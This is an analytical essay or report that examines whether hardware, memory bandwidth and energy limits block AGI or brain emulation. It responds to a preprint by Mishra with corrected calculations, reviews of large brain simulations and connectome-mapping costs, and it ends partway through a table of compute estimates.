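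Running several copies of the same brain side by side doesn't help much either. If neurons fire once a second and each time step is one millisecond, only about one copy in a thousand needs a particular connection's weight at any given step, so a thousand copies would use each fetched weight about once. If the copies were learning, their weights would also drift apart, and they could no longer share them.

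In this sense, Mishra is right that GPUs are the wrong hardware for brains. But this argument is about efficiency and does not support the idea that transformers on GPUs face the same problem. A memory-traffic figure that assumes each fetched weight is used once is of little use for judging a system that uses each weight hundreds of times.

Transformers lose some of this advantage when generating text. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before, so a single user's answer allows almost no reuse. Providers compensate by serving many users at once. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes the number of simultaneous users as the main way to trade the speed of each answer against the hardware's total output.

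Users can share the same weights, but the model also stores numbers for the earlier tokens in each conversation, and these differ from user to user. With long conversations and many users, these numbers take up a lot of memory, and the chip has to read them again for every new token. Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, often limits the running of AI models. The von Neumann bottleneck is therefore a practical problem for transformers too, making answers slower or more expensive.

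The advantage also depends on everyone using the same weights. A system that kept learning from each user, changing all its weights separately for each one, would have much less to share and in that respect would be closer to a brain.

### Memory keeps falling behind

Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth for a long time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* compares two Nvidia chips, the A100 from 2020 and the B200 from about four years later. Peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold between them, while memory bandwidth rose about fourfold. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit arithmetic speed per watt grew 55.4% a year and bandwidth per watt grew 19.4%. Over four years, that compounds to nearly sixfold for arithmetic and twofold for bandwidth.

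Rubin partly breaks the pattern. It does 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 208 per byte of bandwidth, down from 295 for the H100. But Nvidia has put much of its recent effort into less precise arithmetic. With the four-bit numbers Nvidia now offers for training, Rubin does about 1,800 operations per byte. Four-bit weights also take a quarter of the bandwidth of 16-bit ones, so smaller numbers reduce memory traffic as well as speeding up the arithmetic.

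The slow improvement in memory matters mainly for cost. Del Sozzo et al. found that memory size and bandwidth per dollar grew by only 5.8% and 5.6% a year. At that rate, the price of a given amount of bandwidth takes about 13 years to halve. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* reports that the cost of high-bandwidth memory, per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. Taller stacks of memory chips are harder to make, and the capacity of each chip is growing more slowly. Epoch AI adds that demand has exceeded supply and that prices spiked in early 2026.

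Over roughly the same period, from 2022 to 2025, the cost per gigabyte of ordinary DRAM fell by 46%, though prices for all kinds of memory surged in 2026. A brain emulation that kept its weights in long runs would need capacity more than speed, so ordinary DRAM might suit it better than the expensive high-bandwidth memory beside a GPU. Nvidia's Rubin rack already has room for up to 54 TB of low-power DRAM, more than twice its high-bandwidth capacity. A conventional machine designed specifically for brain emulation would probably have more of this cheaper memory and far fewer arithmetic units.

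## What does the brain's energy advantage prove?

Mishra's third barrier is power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Mishra writes in the preprint's abstract that emulating it on silicon would take about 6 megawatts (MW), or 300,000 times as much. The brain's advantage is real and probably about that large. But Mishra's calculation doesn't produce the 6 MW figure, and high power consumption is weak evidence about whether AGI is possible.

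### Where the 6 megawatts come from

Power is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy each one uses. Mishra assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, and that an H100 spends 60 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) on each:

10¹⁴ per second × 60 pJ = 6,000 watts, or 6 kilowatts (kW)

Mishra adds that fetching data from memory takes about ten times as much energy as the arithmetic, which brings the total to about 60 kW. The preprint then gives a range of 60 kW to 6 MW, and no step accounts for the extra factor of 100. Mishra attributes the range to memory design and to how often the chip finds its data in a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. But the 60 kW figure already assumes a trip to main memory for every operation, so better caching could only lower it. The abstract reports only the upper end of the range.

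The 60 pJ figure is also wrong. Mishra divides the H100's 700 watts by 10¹³ operations a second, but the chip performs 989 trillion, about a hundred times as many. Each operation therefore uses 0.7 pJ. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the arithmetic would need about 70 watts, or 140 if each synaptic event takes both a multiplication and an addition.

This correction hardly changes the 60 kW, because memory access uses nearly all the energy. Mishra takes 640 pJ per 64-bit memory access from Horowitz's *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014). Each synaptic event moves 64 bits (eight bytes), so 10¹⁴ events a second would use 64 kW. The 6 × 10¹⁴ events implied by Mishra's second barrier would use 385 kW. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put memory access at about 5 pJ per bit, which would halve both totals, though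 scattered access would raise them.

The same figures show how much energy the von Neumann bottleneck consumes. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 pJ, while fetching one 16-bit number from memory uses about 80 pJ, roughly 500 times as much.

### What real simulations use

Brain emulation on H100s would draw megawatts mostly because storing the weights takes 5,000 to 30,000 chips, depending on the synapse count. At their maximum of 700 watts each, those chips would draw 3.5 to 21 MW. They would draw less if they spent most of their time waiting for data, but servers, networking and cooling would add to the total.

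Measurements of working simulations point to a similar range. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, compared published results for a standard test, a model of the about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface. Researchers measured the energy drawn from the wall socket while the model ran and divided it by the number of synaptic events. The lowest GPU result was 74 nanojoules (nJ), or 74,000 picojoules, per event, on a chip sold for gaming.

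Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, cut the same model's energy use to below 21 nJ with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rewire for a particular job. A GPU has to load and decode instructions, and Lindqvist and Podobas note that on general-purpose chips this can take up to a thousand times as much energy as the computation. An FPGA passes data straight through a circuit the user has already laid out.

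The table scales each of these figures up to a whole brain.

| What the estimate counts | 10¹⁴ events per second | 6 × 10¹⁴ events per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic alone, at the H100's peak efficiency | 70 W | 420 W |
| Memory access at 640 pJ per event | 64 kW | 385 kW |
| Best FPGA measurement | 2.1 MW | 13 MW |
| H100s needed to store the weights, at full power | 3.5 MW | 21 MW |
| Best GPU measurement | 7.4 MW | 45 MW |

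The two rows based on measurements are rough estimates. Both simulations fitted on a single chip, so the figures leave out the energy needed to send spikes between chips. Both also updated every neuron 10,000 times a second, which made neuron updates nearly as common as synaptic events. In a simulation of a brain whose neurons fire once a second, updates at that rate would outnumber synaptic events, and the energy per event would be higher. Longer time steps would avoid much of that extra energy use.

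Simulations can also use less memory. Feng and colleagues recalculate connections when a spike needs them instead of storing them all. This works when the connections follow statistical rules, but emulating a particular person would require that person's actual connections, which a short formula is unlikely to reproduce.

Mishra's 6 MW is a reasonable estimate of what a brain-sized simulation would draw today, although the preprint doesn't derive it. But Mishra's forecast of when silicon will catch up uses a different number. Mishra divides 60 pJ by the brain's 0.2 pJ per synaptic operation to get a 300-fold gap, and estimates that closing it at 15% a year would take about 40 years. With that calculation corrected, the gap is about 3.5-fold for arithmetic alone. It is about 3,000-fold for memory access and about 370,000-fold for the best measured GPU simulation.

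The 15% rate may also be too low. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the energy efficiency of GPUs doubled about every 2.7 years over a 15-year period, an improvement of 29% a year. In results collected by Senk and colleagues, the best GPU figure fell from 470 nJ in 2018 to 74 nJ in 2023 because both software and chips improved.

Even so, conventional chips may never match the brain's energy efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that the chips could improve about 200-fold before reaching physical limits. If a whole 6 MW machine improved by that much, it would still draw 30 kW, as much as 1,500 brains.

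### What the electricity would cost

At an assumed price of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, running at 6 MW costs $480 an hour. If a skilled worker costs an employer $100 an hour, powering one emulated brain would cost about as much as employing five of them. At 385 kW, it would cost about $31 an hour, less than one worker.

For a large AI company, 6 MW is a small amount of power. The New Carlisle site alone could run about 170 such emulations.

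The hardware would cost far more than the electricity. Buying 30,000 H100s for $900 million works out to about $20,500 an hour over five years of continuous use, while the electricity to run them at full power costs $1,680 an hour.

### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

Some writers go further, arguing that if evolution has already brought the brain's efficiency close to the physical limits of computation, computers will have to get close to those limits too before AGI is possible.

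The limit they have in mind is the *Landauer limit*, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and after someone erases it, it has one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings must gain some, which means absorbing heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is

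k × T × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69.

Mishra says that synapses operate at 100 to 1,000 times this limit, which contradicts the preprint's other figures. A synaptic operation that uses 0.2 pJ is at about 70 million times the limit. Mishra also gives 1 to 10 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) for a single synaptic transmission, excluding the brain's other energy use, and even that is at least 300,000 times the limit.

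The limit applies to erasing one bit, and a synaptic event may do the work of many erasures, so these ratios don't directly measure waste. Estimates for computers also vary, depending largely on what counts as an operation. Mishra puts current chips at 10,000 to 100,000 times the limit. *A path toward ultra-low-energy computing*, by Debenedictis, Frank and colleagues, puts computers at 100 to 10,000 times a limit of roughly kT per operation.

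The best-known case that the brain is near the limit is Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*. He argues that the basic Landauer figure is too low to be useful, because a bit stored with so little energy has a 50% chance of being wrong. A reliable bit needs about 50 times as much. Cannell then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which needs at least one bit's worth of energy to pass a signal on. This gives a total of 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's wiring.

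Cannell estimates that synapses add a similar amount. He treats each synaptic event as an analogue multiplication, which represents numbers by amounts of electric charge. Precision equivalent to eight bits takes about 100,000 charged particles, so the minimum energy is far higher than for a simple switch. Cannell concludes that a brain using about 10 watts is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

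In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. An AI that reached human level could find enormous improvements in hardware if Yudkowsky is right, but would have much less room for a sudden leap if Cannell is.

DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Representing a bit reliably does take more energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so only the basic Landauer amount has to become heat. A computer can also multiply digitally instead of with analogue signals, and DaemonicSigil calculates that the minimum energy for a digital eight-bit multiplication is roughly 20,000 times lower than for Cannell's analogue one. Moving information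 has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered that the argument was only about the kind of computer people know how to build, which turns the energy of each bit into heat. *Reversible* computers, which would recover that energy, may never be practical. But Cannell agreed that the claim should have read "limits for conventional computation". That makes it a claim about engineering, and future inventions could overturn it.

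The wire model was inaccurate even for conventional machines. Cannell and two others funded a prize for checking the essay, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) describes the winning objections. One used the example of 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable, which loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre as heat. That is roughly 1/200 of the minimum Cannell claimed, which was about 10. Steven Byrnes, another winner, pointed out that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at almost the same time. The wire therefore doesn't copy a bit from tile to tile, and the Landauer limit doesn't apply in the way Cannell claimed.

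The organiser, who admitted to judging as a layman, had given a talk on Cannell's ideas but became "much more skeptical". The critics seem to be right about the physics. Cannell's weaker claim may still hold, because for practical reasons real wires on chips use about 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The brain could be hard to beat with familiar technology even if it is far from any fundamental limit.

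### Would an efficient brain mean late AGI?

*Brain Efficiency* infers from its claims about hardware that "AGI is first feasible only near the end of Moore's Law", the long trend towards smaller and more numerous transistors. Even if Cannell is right about the hardware, this conclusion follows only if AGI must be roughly as efficient as a brain. Evolution strongly favoured saving energy because an animal has to find food for its brain and keep it cool, but a company can buy more electricity and build a bigger machine. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* suggested that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argues that the first step towards AGI is finding algorithms as capable as the brain's, rather than hardware as efficient.

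Cannell didn't expect AGI to need brain-like efficiency at first. The essay estimates that about 1,000 GPUs of the 2021 generation could hold an artificial network the size of the brain. Reading all its weights 100 times a second would use about 300 kW, but the GPUs could run 1,000 copies at once and share that power among them. Each copy would then need about 1 kW or less in total, which costs around eight cents an hour at the same electricity price. Cannell also expected AGI soon, predicting it "near the end of Moore's Law" and believing that end was close. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell predicted that AGI would take about as much training computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

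The 1 kW estimate is thousands of times lower than Mishra's 6 MW, mainly because it is for an artificial network rather than a spiking brain. Copies of an artificial network can share each weight fetched from memory, while copies of a spiking brain mostly can't. The energy a brain-sized system needs therefore depends heavily on whether it has to work like a brain.

Efficiency does limit how many such systems the world could run. A comment in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculates that the world's entire power production, which it puts at under 5 terawatts, would support 250 million AGIs at 20 kW each. At 6 MW each, it would support about 830,000. If AGI were that expensive to run, people would use it for valuable research long before they used it for ordinary office work. A high enough power requirement would make AGI effectively impossible. A system that needed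 a billion times the brain's power, for example, would draw 20 gigawatts, about as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce. Mishra's estimate is thousands of times lower than that.

### Energy per finished task

Comparing energy per operation is fair only if both systems need the same number of operations. A brain emulation, by definition, needs roughly as many as the brain. A transformer may need far more or far fewer for the same task, so energy per task is the better comparison.

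A brain uses about 0.16 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in an eight-hour workday. But it depends on the rest of the body, and an adult's whole body uses about 100 watts around the clock, or 2.4 kWh a day.

If the transformer uses 200 billion weights for each token, it does 400 billion operations, which take 0.28 joules at the H100's best efficiency. If the chips reach only 10% of their peak speed while drawing full power, and cooling and other equipment double the total, each token uses about 5.7 joules.

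| Tokens needed for one day's human work | Energy used by the model | Compared with the brain alone | Compared with the whole body |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 0.16 kWh | about the same | one-fifteenth |
| 1 million | 1.6 kWh | 10 times as much | two-thirds |
| 10 million | 16 kWh | 100 times as much | 7 times as much |

A different model or a less efficient data centre could easily change these results tenfold. Failed attempts and the time people spend checking the answers also make the model less efficient. But even the most expensive case in the table uses only about $1.30 of electricity.

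Training adds to the energy used by both a brain and an AI model. A brain uses about 4,400 kWh in its first 25 years. A training run that drew 100 MW for 100 days would use 240 million kWh, about as much as 55,000 brains use in their first 25 years. But every copy of the model can use the result, so the energy added per task depends on how many tasks the copies do. Training adds 0.24 kWh to each task if they do a billion, but 240 kWh if they do only a million, which is 1,500 times what a brain uses in a working day.

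## Has a brain-sized network already been run on ordinary hardware?

Supercomputers built from conventional chips have run networks with as many neurons and synapses as the human brain, though none of those networks behaves like a brain. These runs test Mishra's barriers in practice, because each one had to send spikes between chips and fetch synapse data from memory.

### The largest runs

Feng and colleagues reported the most recent brain-sized simulation in September 2026. Their program, CerebroSim, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. Each node has two 304-core processors, 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The machine has no neuromorphic parts.

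CerebroSim uses the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, one of the simplest models that produces spikes. A single number represents the neuron's voltage, which drifts back towards a resting value between incoming spikes and resets when the neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one such neuron takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond.

To wire the network, Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks. One kind of MRI scan measured the amount of grey matter in each block, which set the number of neurons. A diffusion scan gave the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. The program then chose the individual connections at random, and their strengths and delays too. The strengths stay fixed during the run, so the network can't learn.

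The Digital Brain, which a team at Fudan University published in 2024, also has 86 billion neurons, but only 47.8 trillion synapses. Its wiring likewise comes from scans of large blocks of tissue. The neurons are slightly more elaborate versions of the integrate-and-fire model, with four types of receptor. The simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, which comes to less than five bytes per synapse.

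The neuroscience group at Germany's Jülich Research Centre and its partners want to store every synapse individually, which the Digital Brain doesn't do. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex.

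The researchers have run only much smaller networks. Their largest working simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, whose operator limits larger jobs. To study bigger networks, they had four GPUs build their share of the network as if thousands of others were building the rest. They measured the memory and time this took, but did not simulate any neurons firing. The results suggest that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses and build the network in about a minute and a half. The JUPITER figure is a further extrapolation, based on that machine's newer chips and larger number of nodes. It suggests that the network should fit, but does not estimate how fast it would run.

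A simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku modelled a smaller network in more detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with 86 regions, more than 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments. The model can therefore follow voltages along a neuron's branches, which is impossible when each neuron is represented by a single number. The neurons are still simplified, however. The simulator's website, Neulite, describes the neuron model as "perisomatic", meaning that only the cell body has the active channels that produce spikes.

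IBM had already run a simulation on this scale in 2012, with about 530 billion very simple neurons and more than 100 trillion synapses. It ran at roughly 1/1,500 of real time on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Japan's K computer ran a cortical model with 1.51 billion neurons, according to *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, and then a cerebellar model with 68 billion. In 2019, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* reported a sheet of 6 billion neurons, more than a third of the human cortex. It predicted that machines about 100 times as powerful as the K computer could simulate a whole brain during the 2020s. That prediction has come true for networks of simple neurons.

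| Run | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Times slower than real time | Left out |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | One voltage per neuron | – | Learning, measured wiring |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | One voltage, four receptor types | 65–119 | Most synapses, measured wiring |
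| Jülich random network, 2025 | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | One voltage per neuron | – | Any brain-like wiring |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 32 | Learning, neuromodulators, detailed senses, rest of the brain |
| Human-scale cerebellum, about 2020 | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | One voltage, four receptor types | 578 | Rest of the brain |

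The table gives no speed for CerebroSim because Feng and colleagues report how long the program ran, about 49 minutes for the main computation, but not how much brain time it simulated.

### What limited their speed

During the CerebroSim run, LineShine sustained 24 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second, about 1.1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. Feng and colleagues say that memory is the main limit on delivering spikes to synapses, as Mishra would expect. They reduced the delays by keeping the synapse data in the fastest memory and fetching each item shortly before the processor needed it.

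Communication between nodes was easier to manage. Signals in a brain take time to travel, so a simulated spike doesn't have to arrive at once. In CerebroSim the average delay was 76 time steps, which let the program send most spikes while the processors were busy with other work. It also sent each spike only to the processes that needed it. Together, these measures made the program 59% to 262% faster than with standard routines, which deliver every spike to every process.

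The whole brain needed at least 4,608 nodes because of its memory requirements. Using four times as many made the simulation about 3.8 times as fast, which is close to ideal. For a half-size brain on 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71% because each node had too little computation to keep it busy during communication with other nodes. Adding machines therefore speeds up a simulation only to a point.

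Communication mattered more in the Digital Brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons attributes its slow speed mainly to the cables between GPUs, which left the chips waiting for messages. Mishra's formula allows a rough check. At the highest firing rate the team tried, 30 spikes per neuron per second, the simulation processed about 12 trillion synaptic events per second of running time. At eight bytes per event, each GPU moved only about 7 gigabytes per second, far below the advertised bandwidth of such GPUs, which is usually several hundred. This is consistent with Schons's explanation, but inefficient, scattered memory access could also produce a figure this low.

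The number of spikes can't explain all of the slowdown either. Raising the firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes a second apparently increased the slowdown from 65 to 119 times real time, so about four times as many spikes took less than twice as long to simulate. A straight line through those two points suggests about three-quarters of the running time at the lower rate went on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes, probably updating every neuron and synchronizing thousands of GPUs.

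Golosio and colleagues also name communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. But their biggest test required unusually heavy communication, because any neuron could connect to any other. Their model of the macaque's visual cortex, which has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, is wired more realistically. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 older GPUs.

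Arithmetic probably limited the speed of the mouse cortex simulation. Each Fugaku node simulated only about 60 neurons, compared with nearly 5 million per node on LineShine. Feng and colleagues note that the model kept getting faster as the team added nodes, up to more than 150,000. This speedup would be unlikely if the nodes spent most of their time waiting for one another.

Two of Mishra's barriers, communication and memory, do show up in real simulations. But the human-scale runs all finished, and those with a known speed ran 65 to about 1,500 times slower than real time.

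### Why none of these is an emulation

An average block in CerebroSim contains about 870,000 neurons in the cortex and 46 million in the rest of the brain. The scans can't show which neurons within a block connect to which, so the program connects them at random. If a person's memories and skills depend on which synapses are strong, as most neuroscientists believe, CerebroSim contains none of that person's memories or skills. The Digital Brain has the same problem. Its entire wiring diagram, as Schons points out, was extrapolated from one MRI scan of an author's brain. It also has only about 600 synapses per neuron on average.

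The mouse cortex simulation uses better biological data, from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. But it has no plasticity, so its connections don't change with experience, and it lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it in a resting state, when the simulated mouse isn't doing anything. Arkhipov told GeekWire that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

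Researchers have also done little to check these models against behaviour. Feng and colleagues show firing patterns from 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic conditions and describe the differences. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and real brain scans. Researchers tested the cerebellum model on the K computer more specifically, using a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. One type of simulated neuron fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range of 20 to 100 measured in animals.

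The Digital Brain's builders also adjusted the model until its activity resembled a volunteer's brain scans during a task that involved looking at pictures. The correlation between simulated and scanned activity was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, the model's predictions of people's emotional ratings of the pictures correlated at 0.655 with the real ratings. These results don't establish that the simulated brain works in the same way as the real one, because the model was tuned to match the scans and many different settings of a large model can produce similar overall activity.

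A much smaller simulation has stronger evidence behind it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain with about 127,000 neurons, wired according to a map of a fly's synapses. Its builders fitted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. They compared 164 predictions with experiments on feeding and grooming, and 91% were correct. The model has less than a millionth as many synapses as CerebroSim. It is not an emulation of a fly either, since most of its neurons stay silent and it doesn't fly or learn. Still, using real wiring seems to have improved accuracy more than simulating a vast number of neurons with invented wiring.

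### The shortage of data

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, repeats their judgement that missing data is a bigger obstacle than hardware. It compares 12 landmark simulations on ten measures of biological realism and finds limited behavioural validation. The summary also seeks funding, listing projects for donors at each level of spending, which is a reason for some caution. However, Feng and colleagues, who work on supercomputing, also call the scarcity of detailed recordings a key challenge.

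Hardware can't be what is holding back emulation of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has about 300 neurons, and according to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple simulated neurons. Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but forty years later there is still no faithful emulation. Even the best recordings cover only about half of its neurons, for a few minutes at a time, partly because the worm wriggles too much for researchers to follow them all.

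Mapping a larger brain means preserving it, slicing or expanding the tissue, imaging it, and tracing every neuron through the images. Software does most of the tracing, but people have to find and correct its mistakes. The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent maps of flies and larval fish cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger and more tangled, so checking the tracing alone costs up to $1,000 per neuron.

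At $1,000 per neuron, checking a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion, and checking a human brain would cost $86 trillion. Schons calculates that the full cost per neuron has to fall to about $10 to map a mouse brain for $1 billion, and to one cent to map a human brain for the same amount.

Mapping costs may fall quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse map would require $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking, but only $200 million to $300 million for imaging. Since then Google has released PATHFINDER, an AI system that reduces the human work by a factor of about 80. Other researchers are labeling neurons with distinctive proteins to make them easier to tell apart. Schons now thinks a first mouse map could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. Scaling up that estimate gives about $100 billion for the first human map.

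Schons also estimates that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, though the date could be off by decades. That budget is smaller than the $100 billion for the map alone, so it appears to depend on mapping becoming even cheaper. Storing the images would also be a problem, because at the resolution needed to trace neurons they would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression. The world's total storage capacity in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes.

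A map made with electron microscopes also shows where synapses are but little about the molecules that determine what each one does. Researchers would normally fill that gap by recording the living brain, but the human recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe cover only hundreds of its 86 billion neurons. To emulate a human brain, scientists will probably have to infer how neurons behave from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

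### Would more realism bring the hardware limit back?

A defender of Mishra could reply that hardware looks like a minor problem only because these simulations are crude. Hardware might become the main barrier again if the simulations included realistic neurons and learning and ran in real time.

The reply is strong for realistic neurons. Feng and colleagues estimate that the mouse simulation performed 7.31 quadrillion operations a second. It ran 32 times slower than real time, so each neuron needed about 26 billion operations per second of brain activity, roughly a million times as many as in the simplest model. Arkhipov expects a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, to fit on Fugaku. But each node would have to simulate about 600 times more neurons than in the mouse simulation, so one second of brain activity could take more than five hours.

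Simulating the human cortex's 16 billion neurons in the same detail and in real time would take about 400 quintillion operations a second. The largest AI site in May 2026, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, could theoretically do about 750 quintillion at 16-bit precision. But Fugaku reached only about 2% of its peak speed in the mouse run. At the same efficiency, the AI site would simulate the cortex about 30 times slower than real time. The equations would probably need 32-bit precision, which is about 15 times slower on an H100, so the simulation could run more than 400 times slower than real time.

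Smaller models can also run slowly. *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* describes a model of about 10,000 neurons, some with more than 700 compartments, that took about two hours to simulate one second of activity.

However, this limit differs from the ones Mishra describes. Detailed neurons need far more arithmetic per spike, and conventional chips are best at arithmetic. As the neurons become more realistic, communication and memory bandwidth should account for a smaller share of the running time.

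It's also unclear whether an emulation needs that much detail, let alone whether intelligence does. Zanichelli and colleagues say that two to five compartments per neuron may be enough to capture the important interactions in many situations. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron with one to five compartments takes 0.3 million to 4 million operations a second. If the same figures apply to human neurons, a whole brain would need at most about 0.34 quintillion operations a second, or 14 times what LineShine sustained. Schons instead estimates about 10 quintillion, which would require 20,000 GPUs, and expects them to spend most of their time moving data.

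Learning would mainly increase the memory needed. In a test on part of the brain, CerebroSim's method of recalculating synapses, together with a more compact index, cut memory use to 22% of the original. A network that learns would lose most of that saving because it has to store the strength of every synapse and write each change back to memory. Existing AI data centres have enough memory for this, but the extra writes would slow the simulation.

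Speed matters most if the network has to learn from scratch. Five minutes of activity in the Digital Brain took between 5 and 10 hours to simulate. At that rate, raising a simulated child to the age of 20 would take at least 1,300 years. An emulation copied from an adult brain would start with what the adult had learned, but simulating one day of its life would still take more than two months.

The half-brain test on LineShine showed that reaching real time would take more than extra machines. The laws of physics seem to leave room for a faster simulation. A message takes about one microsecond to travel between neighbouring nodes on LineShine, so it could pass through dozens of nodes in a single time step, even if each step lasted only a tenth of a millisecond. Keeping thousands of processors equally busy is harder, because some parts of the brain are much more active than others.

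## Does AGI require copying the brain?

Mishra doesn't defend the premise that AGI requires brain emulation, so the case for it has to come from elsewhere, mainly from estimates of how much computation a brain performs.

### Copying a mechanism and matching its function

Steven Byrnes (2023) points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a laptop can multiply two numbers in two ways. It can use its own multiplication circuits, which takes a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, tracking how thousands of transistors and wires affect one another. The simulation gives the same answer but is orders of magnitude slower. Someone who knew only the slow method would badly overestimate how much computing power arithmetic requires.

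Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could play its games well enough, though some games needed special patches and the picture wasn't always identical. In 2011 a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. By clock speed alone, perfect emulation took over a hundred times as much computing power as emulation that was good enough to play the games.

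Counting every physical event in a brain as an operation could overstate the brain's computing power. The same method would overrate a chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, which at 2 gigahertz could switch up to 1.6 × 10²⁰ times a second, and counting each switch as an operation would overstate the chip's arithmetic speed 160,000-fold. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, lists this kind of error among the reasons estimates for the brain may be too high.

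The big attraction of copying the brain is that it takes less understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argue that an emulator needs detailed data on the brain's parts and the rules by which they change from moment to moment, but no explanation of how the whole produces intelligence. Matching a brain function with less computation usually requires knowing what the function is, and the methods of neuroscience are not good at revealing this. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the field's standard methods to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of the chip, the methods found structure in the data without explaining how the chip processes information.

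AI developers mostly avoid this problem by training, which searches for a program that does the task, so nobody has to write it or copy it from a brain. The resulting program can be small. In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that superhuman chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes guesses that such a program needs fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Chess is a narrow task, and Christiano added that science probably makes better use of a human brain, though he didn't think anyone knew how much better.

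### How much computation does a brain do?

The answer depends on how much of the brain's detail a model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom define eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions, and estimate the arithmetic needed to run some of them in real time. The last column below converts their figures into the number of H100s needed at peak speed.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | H100s |
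|---|---:|---:|
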